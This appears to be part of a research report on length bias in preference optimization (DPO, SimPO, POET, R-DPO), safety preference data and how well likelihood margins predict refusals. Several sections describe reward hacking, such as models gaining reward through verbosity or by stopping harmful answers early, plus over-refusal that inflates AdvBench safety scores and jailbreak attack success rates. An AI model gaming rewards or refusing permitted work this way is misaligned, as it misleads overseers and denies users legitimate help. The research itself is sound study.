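| Loss | Weight of a refusal token | Weight of a harmful token | Margin $m$ |
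|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.30 |
| SimPO | 0.133 | 0.0067 | rises by 0.74 |
| LN-DPO | 0.133 | 0.0067 | +0.74 |
| R-DPO | 0.1 | 0.1 | −3.15 |
| SamPO | 0.1 | 0.1 for 15 random tokens, 0 for the rest | +0.56 on average |
| POET | 0.1 | 0.1 for the first 15 tokens, 0 for the rest | +0.56 |
| LD-DPO | 0.1 | 0.1 for the first 15 tokens, 0.05 for the rest | +0.13 |

The SimPO entry is a change in margin because SimPO has no reference model, so its margin also depends on how probable the two texts were before training. R-DPO's margin is the most negative because the refusal needs a bigger lead, 28.5 nats, before the pull falls to 0.5. The lower margin doesn't mean that R-DPO favours the harmful answer more than DPO does.

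SamPO and POET give the same result here only because the harmful answer changed evenly from start to end. If training had lowered the log-probability of each of its first five tokens by 2 nats and raised that of the rest by 0.03, POET's margin would be 1.57 and SamPO's would average 0.61, because a random sample of 15 tokens out of 300 usually includes none of those five. Real training can produce changes this uneven. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and found that most tokens changed by less than 2.5 nats, while the token that fell furthest in an answer often fell by around 10.

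### Results on chat benchmarks

Xiao and colleagues added POET to DPO on four models and tested them on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard has 500 technical queries, and a judge compares the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. The table gives win rates in percent, which are length-controlled for AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, DPO + POET | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, DPO + POET |
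|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.2 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 16.9 | 28.4 | 18.6 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 65.9 | 70.4 | 36.3 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 78.4 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 61.7 |

The gains were large for the base models, which had received only basic chat training, and mixed for the instruct models. POET also shortened the instruct models' answers, which probably lowered their Arena-Hard scores because those scores aren't adjusted for length.

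Two further tests on Mistral help to explain the gain. When Xiao and colleagues cut each answer to half its own length, the length-controlled win rate was 17.2%. When they first cut both answers to equal length and then halved them, it was 24.9%, so equal lengths mattered more than short ones. SamPO, which also counts equal numbers of tokens but picks them at random, reached 22.4%, so equal token counts alone may explain most of POET's improvement over DPO, and its focus on the opening much less. When combined with SimPO, POET raised the win rate from 20.0% to 24.2%, while SamPO left it about the same, at 19.6%. SimPO already divides by length, which left less length bias for equal token counts to correct.

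Shortening an answer can also remove what made people prefer it. Xiao and colleagues checked this by having a model complete the shortened answers and a reward model rank the results. The ranking stayed the same in 91.4% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the data. In a separate comparison using SimPO on Llama 3 8B, POET lowered the length-controlled win rate by 2.8 points on data where the ranking stayed the same in 93.8% of cases, and raised it by 2.0 and 2.9 points where that figure was above 98%.

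Other recent studies combine length normalization with other changes, so their gains are harder to attribute to length normalization alone. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) divided the implicit reward by length and also accounted for how strongly annotators preferred an answer and how uncertain each prompt was. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their method had a length-controlled win rate of 21.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO. Im and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the combined length-normalized probability of the two answers near its original level. They reported a relative gain of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 with the same Llama model.

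The clearest result against normalization comes from Huang, Li and colleagues. Their method weights each token by how much attention the model pays to it when judging which of two answers is better. In its standard form, the weights in an answer add up to the number of tokens, as in DPO. The researchers also trained a version in which the weights add up to 1, which normalizes for length. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the change had opposite effects on different benchmarks:

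| Measure | Not normalized | Normalized |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate | 60.8% | 62.0% |
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate | 58.3% | 55.7% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.19 | 6.79 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 52.1% | 44.6% |

The researchers raised $\beta$ from 0.005 to 2.0 to compensate for the smaller weights. At this dataset's average answer length, about 360 tokens, this keeps the weight per token nearly the same, so a badly chosen $\beta$ is unlikely to explain the whole drop. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and Meng and colleagues found that it separates training methods poorly. The drop of more than seven points on Arena-Hard is stronger evidence, though it comes from one model and a loss with unusual token weights.

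### Do the corrections remove the preference for length?

Ferrara and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgments from 227 human annotators. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several losses and measured the length of the models' answers. They also computed a gap, defined as reward accuracy on held-out pairs where one answer is much longer minus reward accuracy on the other held-out pairs. A positive gap suggests that the implicit reward uses length to predict what annotators prefer.

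| Loss | Tokens per answer, 0.5B | Gap, 0.5B | Tokens per answer, 8B | Gap, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| BA-DPO, one shared $\theta$ | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |

The smaller model gave longer answers with SamPO than with DPO. For the larger model, the difference was within the variation between training runs. But Liu and colleagues found that SamPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 3 to 38 tokens shorter than DPO's in all six of their settings, and Xiao and colleagues also found shorter answers when they added SamPO to DPO. The datasets may explain the disagreement. SamPO removes the advantage that a long answer gets from having more terms in the sum, but it doesn't remove a preference for length from the labels. MultiPref's annotators clearly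 preferred longer answers, and a model can learn this preference from the tokens that remain, for example by becoming more likely to begin another paragraph.

R-DPO shortened answers to almost the reference model's length, but its gap was negative. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that it inverted the bias, making the model prefer the shorter answer. The gap alone is weak evidence for this. If length swayed the annotators, a reward that ignored length should also have a negative gap, because it would agree with them less often on pairs that differ in length. The R-DPO models also still wrote slightly longer answers than the reference models. Too strong a penalty does clearly cause damage, though. At the published setting of $\alpha = 0.02$, the smaller model's answers collapsed to 138 tokens and used more Markdown formatting than DPO's.

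### Should the reward be a sum or an average?

These mixed results reflect a disagreement about what the reward should be. Meng and colleagues argue for the token mean partly because they consider it close to the quantity that guides generation. After DPO training, the rejected answer still had the higher token mean in almost half of the training pairs where the preferred answer had the higher reward. But the token mean guides generation only in certain search procedures, such as beam search, which keeps and ranks several candidate texts. Ordinary sampling does not use it, and Meng and colleagues sampled the answers they submitted to AlpacaEval 2.

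Liu and colleagues tried to prove that DPO is sensitive to length. They compared how fast the loss changes with the probability of each answer:

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}.$$

The ratio of the loss's derivatives with respect to the two answers' probabilities doesn't show which answer will change more, because an optimizer changes a model's weights, not its answer probabilities directly. The ratio also depends on the choice of units. With probabilities, the loss appears to respond more strongly to the longer answer, because longer answers have lower probabilities. But derivatives with respect to log-probabilities are equal in size for the two answers, whatever their lengths. The better argument against summing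 token log-probabilities is that small changes add up over more tokens in a longer answer.

Huang, Li and colleagues defend summing over tokens without dividing by length. DPO is derived from an objective that maximizes the total reward of an answer. They speculate that normalization lowered their scores because it makes the model maximize the average reward per token instead.

A short derivation supports the broader point that averaging changes the objective. Suppose people's preferences follow a reward $r$, and LN-DPO training fits those preferences perfectly. Then the length-normalized log-ratio must equal the reward up to a constant for each prompt, which gives

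$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,n\,(r(x, y) - c(x))/\beta},$$

where $n$ is the answer's length and $c(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Unlike in DPO's optimum, the factor that multiplies an answer's probability depends on its length as well as its reward. With $\beta = 2$ and a reward 0.1 above $c(x)$, the model becomes about twice as likely to give a particular 15-token answer, but more than three million times as likely to give a particular 300-token one. With a reward 0.1 below $c(x)$, the probability of the short answer is roughly halved, while that of the long one falls more than three-million-fold.

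So if training reached the optimum, the sum would be neutral about length, unlike the average. In practice, training may fall short of the optimum, and summed rewards can then still depend on length. Both sides can therefore be right, and experiments are needed to find the better choice in a given case. The existing experiments mostly use pairs of similar length, so they provide little evidence about pairs in which one answer is 20 times as long as the other.

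### Stopping early instead of answering better

In *REFA*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues describe how a model can satisfy a length-normalized loss by cutting its low-quality answers short, without learning what makes them bad. They call this the URSLA shortcut and counter it by adding a loss term that controls the probability of the end-of-sequence token, which ends an answer.

The token mean is one plausible reason why stopping early would help. Later tokens are usually easier to predict, so the 200-token answer in the earlier example had a mean of −0.48, while its first 20 tokens had a mean of −1.2. Cutting that answer to its first 20 tokens, if it were the rejected one, would raise SimPO's margin by 1.44 at $\beta = 2$ without improving the content.

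In most preference training the rejected text is fixed, so the model can't shorten it, but it can make the full text less probable by becoming more likely to stop partway through. Suppose a harmful answer has 20 sentences and the model learns to have a 20% chance of stopping after each of the first 19. The chance of reaching the end falls to 1.4%, and the answer's log-likelihood falls by 4.2 nats. A summed loss would also reward this, so dividing by length may not be the only cause. The effect could be stronger when developers generate new rejected answers from the model during training, because these answers can get shorter.

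If the rejected answer is long and harmful, training could make safety scores misleading. The model might comply as often as before but stop sooner. Its log-likelihood margin would improve, while its refusal rate would not change. Its harmful-answer rate might also fall if a judge saw only a harmless introduction. Stopping sooner would be a real benefit when the danger lies in the later steps of a procedure, at least until the user asked the model to continue. It would not help when a harmful answer needs only one sentence. The derivation above is consistent with this, since a normalized loss at its optimum suppresses long bad answers far more than short ones. All of this is inference, and the results that Gupta and colleagues highlight don't measure safety. They come from AlpacaEval 2, where their method reached a length-controlled win rate of 52.2% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

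### Tests on safety data

This section discusses eight methods: SimPO, LN-DPO, R-DPO, SamPO, POET, LD-DPO, BA-DPO and REFA. In the experiments this report describes, only POET has a safety rate measured on sampled answers. Meng and colleagues state that SimPO does not explicitly consider safety and that UltraFeedback is mostly about helpfulness. Park and colleagues trained R-DPO on Anthropic's HH data, which includes harmlessness pairs, but used GPT-4 to judge overall quality.

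Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, trained a small Qwen model with LN-DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety preference pairs. They tested whether the preferred answer had the higher token mean. This is ranking accuracy with length normalization, so they scored the model on almost the same quantity that training had raised. They compared ways of using several reference models and did not include DPO without length normalization, so their results don't show what normalization contributed.

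Xiao and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on PKU-SafeRLHF with both DPO and POET, using the safer answer in each pair as the preferred one. They then gave the models the 500 harmful instructions in AdvBench and used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to label the answers. The share of safe answers from Mistral 7B was 45.2% with DPO and 82.1% with POET. For Llama 3 8B, it was 78.3% with DPO and 87.3% with POET.

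Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain to the fact that safe and unsafe answers usually differ from the start. The token weights suggest another reason. When the preferred answer is a short refusal, DPO can widen the margin by making each token in the long harmful answer slightly less likely. At $\beta = 0.1$, lowering the log-probabilities of 300 harmful tokens by 0.1 nats each adds 3.0 to the margin, while raising those of 15 refusal tokens by the same amount adds only 0.15. Training can therefore reduce the loss without making refusal much more likely. POET removes most of the harmful answer's tokens from the loss, so the refusal and the first words of the harmful answer matter more.

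The experiment didn't include SamPO or LN-DPO, so it can't show whether a safety gain of this size requires keeping the opening or only equalizing token counts. Xiao and colleagues also didn't report how often the trained models refused harmless requests, which matters because a model that refused everything would have scored 100% on AdvBench.

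## When does optimization produce verbosity or style instead of safety?

Reward hacking happens when training keeps raising a reward while the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or gets worse. For example, a model could get a perfect AdvBench score by learning to refuse everything. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the usual pattern, in which higher rewards early in training go with answers that people prefer, but later the rewards keep rising while the answers get worse.

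A model can hack a reward that favours some cue that is easier to produce than real quality. In chat models, the best-known cue is length.

### Longer answers for higher rewards

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from longer answers. They trained Llama-7B models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on three helpfulness datasets. Average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT (general questions), from 203 to 257 on Stack (technical questions), and from 59 to 94 on RLCD (dialogue).

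The researchers then sorted the answers into 20-token length bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. If training had only made answers longer, the average reward would rise overall but not within the bins. The gain within bins was 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the answers were already close to the length limit. On WebGPT and Stack, few bins held answers from both before and after training, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. The gain within bins was then 15% of the total on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack.

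Next they replaced the reward model with a formula that rewards only closeness to a target length $L$:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length of } y}{L} - 1\right|.$$

Optimizing for token count worked about as well as optimizing for a reward model trained on thousands of preferences, as judged by simulated annotators built on OpenAI models. The annotators preferred the answers optimized for token count to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 64% on RLCD and 59% on Stack. With the learned reward model, the figures were 58%, 63% and 58%.

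The annotators' taste for long answers can't fully explain this result. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight samples from the starting model on WebGPT, the answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. The model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens but won 56% of the time. They suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetitive filler, so the model had to write more descriptive answers to reach the target length. Training for length may have improved the content too.

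### Correcting the judge for length

Length can also inflate benchmark scores. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested this by changing only the instructions to GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's baseline model. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers is 50% by definition. It rose to 64.3% with instructions to give as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% with instructions to be concise.

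They compute the length-controlled win rate by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(a + b \tanh(\Delta / s) + c\, d_x\big).$$

Here $a$ is the model's general quality compared with the baseline, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $d_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction. The coefficients $b$ and $c$ come from the fit. The tanh function levels off, so very large differences in length have little more effect than large ones. Setting $\Delta$ to zero estimates how often the model would win if both answers had the same length. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

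The regression can attribute losses to length when they have another cause. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting GPT-4's worse answers to a few characters. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to short answers. When they limited how much the regression could attribute to length, the length-controlled rate fell to 12.2%. A model that refuses some harmless instructions might benefit in the same way, since its losing answers would also be its short ones.

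### Safety pairs in which the preferred answer is shorter

In safety data, the preferred answer may be a short refusal, so a model could learn that shorter is better. It could also learn to imitate the style of the preferred answers. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied how the source of the answers affects what models learn from safety pairs.

They started with six base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They gave each model ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of general and safety data, then trained it with DPO on answer pairs for 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They built the pairs in seven ways. In three, the rejected answer came from the model itself, and the preferred answer was the human-chosen one in the dataset, one from GPT-4o, or one from a larger open model. In three others, a reward model picked the best and worst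 answers from a pool generated by the model alone, by six models of similar size, or by eleven models including GPT-4o. The seventh used the dataset's original human-labelled pairs.

They tested each model on 100 harmful instructions from AdvBench. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5, the most harmful score, counted as a successful attack. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

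| Source of the pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.1 | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen over own answer | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 |
| GPT-4o over own answer | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 |
| Larger model over own answer | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Best and worst of six models | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 |
| Best and worst of eleven models | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 |
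| Original human-labelled pairs | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 |
| Best and worst of own answers | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 |

Pairs made only of the model's own answers gave the lowest rate for all six models. With 100 instructions, their lead of two or three points over the eleven-model pool means little. But the three methods that always preferred an outside answer did at least 29 points worse than the model's own pairs, far too much to be chance. General benchmarks did not reveal this difference. When the researchers built pairs from general chat prompts in the same ways, each model's average score on five standard tests varied by no more than about two points.

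The training loss was misleading too. With GPT-4o's answers on the preferred side, it fell almost to zero within the first few steps, while with the model's own pairs it stayed fairly high and declined slowly. A difference in style could produce such a fast drop. Suppose both answers have 200 tokens, and training makes each token of GPT-4o's answer 0.15 nats more likely and each token of the model's own answer 0.15 nats less likely. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in the study, the reward margin is $0.1 \times 60 = 6$. The loss is then about 0.002, and the weight on the pair's gradient has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.002. The model would learn almost nothing more from the pair, even if it had only learned to sound like GPT-4o.

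Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. It scored GPT-4o's answers close to 1 and the model's own close to 0, but the scores overlapped when both answers came from the model. Across all the models and datasets, attacks succeeded least often where the classifier had moderate difficulty. The researchers argue that a model learns superficial patterns from pairs that are too easy to tell apart, and gets too weak a safety signal from pairs that are too hard. However, the cue that makes pairs easy to tell apart may still be relevant to safety. For example, a classifier could easily separate pairs in which every preferred answer refuses and every rejected one complies.

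Refusal phrases were not a reliable sign of safety either. Llama 2 7B's answers lacked a stock refusal phrase 64% of the time after training on pairs with GPT-4o's answers and 66% of the time after training on its own pairs. Despite these similar rates, the judge found successful attacks in 53% of cases for the first version and 10% for the second.

### Was length to blame?

On the safety prompts, the preferred answers, which were the human-chosen ones, were on average much shorter than the models' own. On the general chat prompts, they were longer. To test whether length caused the poor safety results, Wang and colleagues matched the average lengths of the two sets of answers and repeated the training. Attack success fell only from 51% to 49%.

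They tried two other corrections. Removing formatting debris, such as speaker labels and list symbols, raised attack success to 60%. Keeping only pairs in which both answers were equally relevant to the prompt gave a success rate of 53%. They conclude that more complex factors are responsible, but do not identify them.

Length was therefore probably not the main cause, at least for these pairs. If it had been, matching the average lengths should have brought attack success much closer to the 10% to 22% that Llama 2 7B reached with its own pairs or the original labels. (Judging by the uncorrected rate of 51%, the researchers appear to have run these tests only on Llama 2 7B.) With 100 instructions, a difference between two such rates is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so length might still have contributed modestly. Lengths could also still differ within individual pairs, and the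 researchers didn't try the correction on the GPT-4o pairs, which had the near-zero loss.

Style remains a plausible cause, but the experiments don't establish it. Formatting debris is only a small part of style, and nobody tested word choice or tone. Another possible explanation is that the three worst methods never checked which of the two answers was safer. GPT-4o probably refuses most harmful requests, but a model that has already had some safety training may refuse many of them too. When both answers are refusals, the model learns to prefer GPT-4o's wording, and the probability of its own refusal falls. The four better methods all used a reward model or human labels to choose the preferred answer.

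The attack success rate may partly measure style. In one published example, a prompt asks for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities. One model described what such a script should do and named techniques such as buffer overflows, but provided no code. The judge gave this answer the maximum score for harm. A model that learned to sound cooperative could therefore have a high attack success rate even when its answers offered little practical help.

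### Longer answers preferred by clinicians

Preference labels can favour length before any training starts. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons in which clinicians chose between two models' answers to medical questions. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. The preferred answers were systematically longer. Across all answers, clinicians gave a negative harmlessness rating to 49.7% of the long ones and 22.6% of the short ones.

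These figures don't show that length made the answers more dangerous, because answers to longer case descriptions also failed more often (36.9% compared with 22.0%), and difficult cases probably call for longer answers. Comparing two answers to the same question is more informative. In 5,162 such comparisons, the same clinician rated the preferred answer as less harmless than the other in 4.0%, equally harmless in 42.0% and more harmless in 54.0%. Preference therefore rarely conflicted with harmlessness, but in 46% of comparisons the preferred answer was no more harmless than the other.

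Elhassan and colleagues then tested how well different features predicted which answer a clinician would prefer. They used a pseudo-$R^2$, which is 0 if the features are no help and approaches 1 as the predictions become perfect. Accuracy and harmlessness together reached 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness, which the researchers call surface features, reached 0.588. Combining both groups with refusals and referrals to further care gave 0.731. Since 0.551 and 0.588 add up to much more than 0.731, the two groups overlap a lot in what they predict. Completeness is also not really a surface feature in medicine, because leaving out a warning sign can be dangerous.

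Refusals and referrals alone had a pseudo-$R^2$ of only 0.0002. Both were rare and could decide few comparisons, so clinicians may still have cared about them.

The study involved no training, but it shows what a preference-trained model would learn from. When two answers are equally harmless, training on the label can still make the model write longer answers without teaching it anything about harmlessness.

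### What happened when a penalty shortened answers

Developers can also add a length penalty like R-DPO's to reinforcement learning. Lamparth and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a separate reward model, on general chat prompts. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt, four in this case, and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward was

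$$R(x, y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x, y) - \lambda \frac{n}{100},$$

where $R_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $n$ is the number of tokens. The researchers trained four copies at each of three values of $\lambda$. The table gives the averages, along with results for the model before this training.

| Measure | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
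| Answer length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, while TriviaQA uses open factual questions. On TriviaQA, the model also had to state the probability that its answer was correct, and the calibration error measures how far these probabilities were from its actual accuracy. The penalty shortened answers as intended and left MMLU scores unchanged, but at $\lambda = 8$ the model was clearly less accurate on TriviaQA and more overconfident. Training without a penalty did not reduce accuracy or increase overconfidence, so the penalty was responsible for both.

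Most of the overconfidence came from the loss of accuracy. Between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 8$, stated confidence rose by 4 percentage points while accuracy fell by 15. The size of the accuracy drop is uncertain because the 95% interval at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 29% to 52%. The experiment also covers only one model, one reward model and one set of prompts.

Lamparth and colleagues did not measure refusals. Miao and colleagues provide a hint that a length penalty can fail to reduce excessive caution. They trained three models using PPO with a length penalty and tracked how often GPT-4 preferred their responses to those of the starting model. Training was more stable than with plain PPO, but the win rate still declined towards the end. They attribute the decline to habits that a length penalty doesn't catch, such as excessive caution, but they support this with examples and didn't measure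 how common such caution was.

The length penalty still seems to have helped. On prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, GPT-4 preferred answers from the researchers' own method to those from plain PPO in 78% of cases, but to those from PPO with a length penalty in only 52%.

### How training shifts to another cue

Removing one cue can strengthen another even if nobody changes the reward for the second. Suppose an answer has just two features, length and confidence, each measured in standard deviations, and they follow a normal distribution in the reference model with correlation $\rho$. The reward is $w_{\text{len}}$ times length plus $w_{\text{conf}}$ times confidence. At the optimum of the objective from which DPO derives, the averages of the two features shift by

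$$\Delta_{\text{len}} = \frac{w_{\text{len}} + \rho\, w_{\text{conf}}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{conf}} = \frac{w_{\text{conf}} + \rho\, w_{\text{len}}}{\beta}.$$

Longer answers might contain more hedging and so sound less confident, which would make $\rho$ negative. The table uses $\rho = -0.4$, $\beta = 1$ and a fixed confidence reward of 0.5.

| Reward for length | Change in length | Change in confidence |
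|---|---|---|
| +1 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| 0 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| −1 | −1.2 | +0.9 |

With the original reward, the preference for long answers limits the increase in confidence, because long answers contain more hedging. Removing the reward for length makes the increase five times as large, and penalizing length makes it nine times as large. These effects depend on the negative correlation between length and confidence. If the two were uncorrelated, confidence would rise by 0.5 in every row, and if they were positively correlated, removing the reward for length would make the increase smaller.

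Lamparth and colleagues propose a similar explanation for their result. Hedging takes up tokens, and reward models tend to give it lower scores, so the length penalty and the reward model both push a model to drop it. They did not test whether the hedging had disappeared. The explanation also fits the small rise in confidence better than the large fall in accuracy.

In DPO, once a difference in length gives every pair a large reward margin, the training signal weakens and the model learns little else. If a developer matches the lengths, the signal stays strong until the model learns another difference between the chosen and rejected responses, which could be safety but could also be a characteristic phrase or tone. This may be why matching lengths helped so little with the human-chosen pairs in *More is Less*, where the chosen and rejected responses still came from different writers.

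### When length carries information

A preference for longer answers can be justified, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge this, and one of their experiments shows how hard it is to remove only the undesirable part of the preference. They balanced the training pairs so that the preferred answer was no more likely to be the longer one. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Perhaps the reward model had learned little except length, or perhaps balancing removed many pairs in which the longer answer was better because it was more informative.

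Refusals pose the same problem. A bare refusal might take 12 tokens, while one that explains the danger and refers the user to a helpline might take 100. With the GRPO penalty at $\lambda = 8$, the extra 88 tokens lower the reward by 7 points. Unless the reward model scores the fuller refusal at least 7 points higher, training favours the bare one, even though the helpline may be the most useful part of the answer for someone asking about self-harm. None of these experiments tested whether length penalties strip explanations from refusals. Rewarding closeness to a target length, as Singhal and colleagues did, would at least not favour the shortest refusal, but it would reward padding as much as advice of the same length.

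## Do margins on fixed answers predict what a model writes?

A margin between two fixed answers can agree with a model's sampled behaviour in three ways. The signs agree if the margin favours the safe answer wherever the model usually behaves safely. The orderings agree if models or prompts with higher margins also produce safer answers. The changes agree if an intervention, such as fine-tuning, moves the margin and the behaviour in the same direction.

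The summed margin equals the true log-odds of refusal plus a wording term, which depends on how probable the chosen refusal is among all refusals and the chosen compliant answer is among all compliant answers. The margin and the log-odds have the same sign only if the wording term is small or has the same sign as the log-odds. They rank models or prompts in the same order only if the term is about the same for every model or prompt being compared. Their changes agree as long as the term stays about the same while the model changes. Agreement should therefore be easiest to get for changes and hardest for signs.

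### Four measurements of a looped model

Azizi and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They tested looped models, which apply one block of weights repeatedly, and measured how refusal changed as the models ran fewer loops. Most of their results come from the Ouro models, which run four loops at full depth. For generated answers, they report a refusal gap, which is how much more often a model refuses harmful prompts than harmless ones. The gap is zero for a model that always refuses and for one that never does.

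Three of the four measurements use generated text. In plain generation, the model writes up to 512 tokens by greedy decoding. Some models use all 512 tokens for reasoning and never reach an answer, so the forced-answer version caps the reasoning, inserts the token that ends it and judges only what follows. The equal-length version cuts each prompt's forced answers to the length of the shortest one across all loop counts, so a judge that reacts to length can't produce a difference between loop counts. The table gives the refusal gap in percentage points, calculated before the researchers removed broken text.

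| Model | Loops | Plain generation | Forced answer | Equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | 71.2 | 71.7 | 70.0 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 1 | 8.9 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 4 | 82.3 | 83.2 | 82.6 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 | −4.0 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 4 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 83.5 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 44.7 | 58.3 | 58.4 |

With two or more loops, the three measurements differed by at most 3.5 points. With one loop, they differed by up to about 16 points, probably because the models often wrote broken text at that setting. All three show the same large fall, so neither answer length nor unfinished reasoning can explain it.

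The equal-length protocol controls the length of the text the model wrote, while a length-matched pair controls the length of the text the model scores. Like truncation in general, the protocol can miss harmful content, because the shortest answer to a prompt may end before another answer turns harmful.

The fourth measurement is the earlier comparison between a fixed refusal and a sentence that begins to comply, on 200 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The model doesn't generate any text. The researchers subtract the refusal's score from the complying sentence's, so a positive value means the complying sentence scored higher. This reverses the sign of the margin used so far.

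### The fixed sentences against the generated answers

At full depth, Ouro-1.4B gave the complying sentence the higher probability on 89.5% of the harmful prompts. When it wrote its own answers, it refused 88.7% of harmful prompts and gave real help on only 7.9%. The generated answers cover 60 harmful prompts that the probability comparison did not, but the two measurements must still disagree on most of the prompts they share.

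The wording term could easily cause this. A sentence such as "Sure, here is how to ..." repeats the request, so most of its tokens are easy to predict given the first one. The fixed refusal may also differ from the way the model usually refuses. In one published example, Ouro-1.4B's refusal begins "As an AI language model, I cannot", and a fixed refusal that opens differently gets none of the probability the model assigns to that wording.

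The next table compares full depth with the shallowest setting, which for the Ouro models is one loop instead of four. As a control, the researchers removed three quarters of the layers from Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model without loops. The third column gives the change in the average margin on harmful prompts minus the change on harmless ones, which cancels any general shift towards either sentence. The last column counts only coherent answers.

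| Model | Harmful prompts on which the complying sentence scored higher | Change in margin, harmful minus harmless (nats) | Harmful prompts on which the model gave real help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 89.5% → 87.0% | +0.25 | 7.9% → 27.0% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 40.5% → 77.0% | +0.30 | 3.8% → 62.2% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 60.0% → 55.5% | −0.02 | 3.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.5% → 85.0% | +0.88 | 8.9% → 4.7% |

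For the two smaller Ouro models, the average margin and the generated answers changed in the same direction. But for Ouro-1.4B, the share of prompts on which the complying sentence scored higher fell slightly, even though the average margin on harmful prompts rose by 0.17 nats. Few prompts had margins close enough to zero to change sign in that direction. A researcher who only counted signs would have concluded that running one loop made the model slightly safer.

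For Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, harmful help became ten times as common, but the margin showed no clear change (the 95% interval for the relative change runs from −0.07 to +0.03 nats). Broken text is an unlikely explanation, since 96% of this model's answers to harmful prompts were still coherent at one loop. The figures are less certain for the two models where the measurements agreed, because only 152 and 98 of their 260 answers were coherent.

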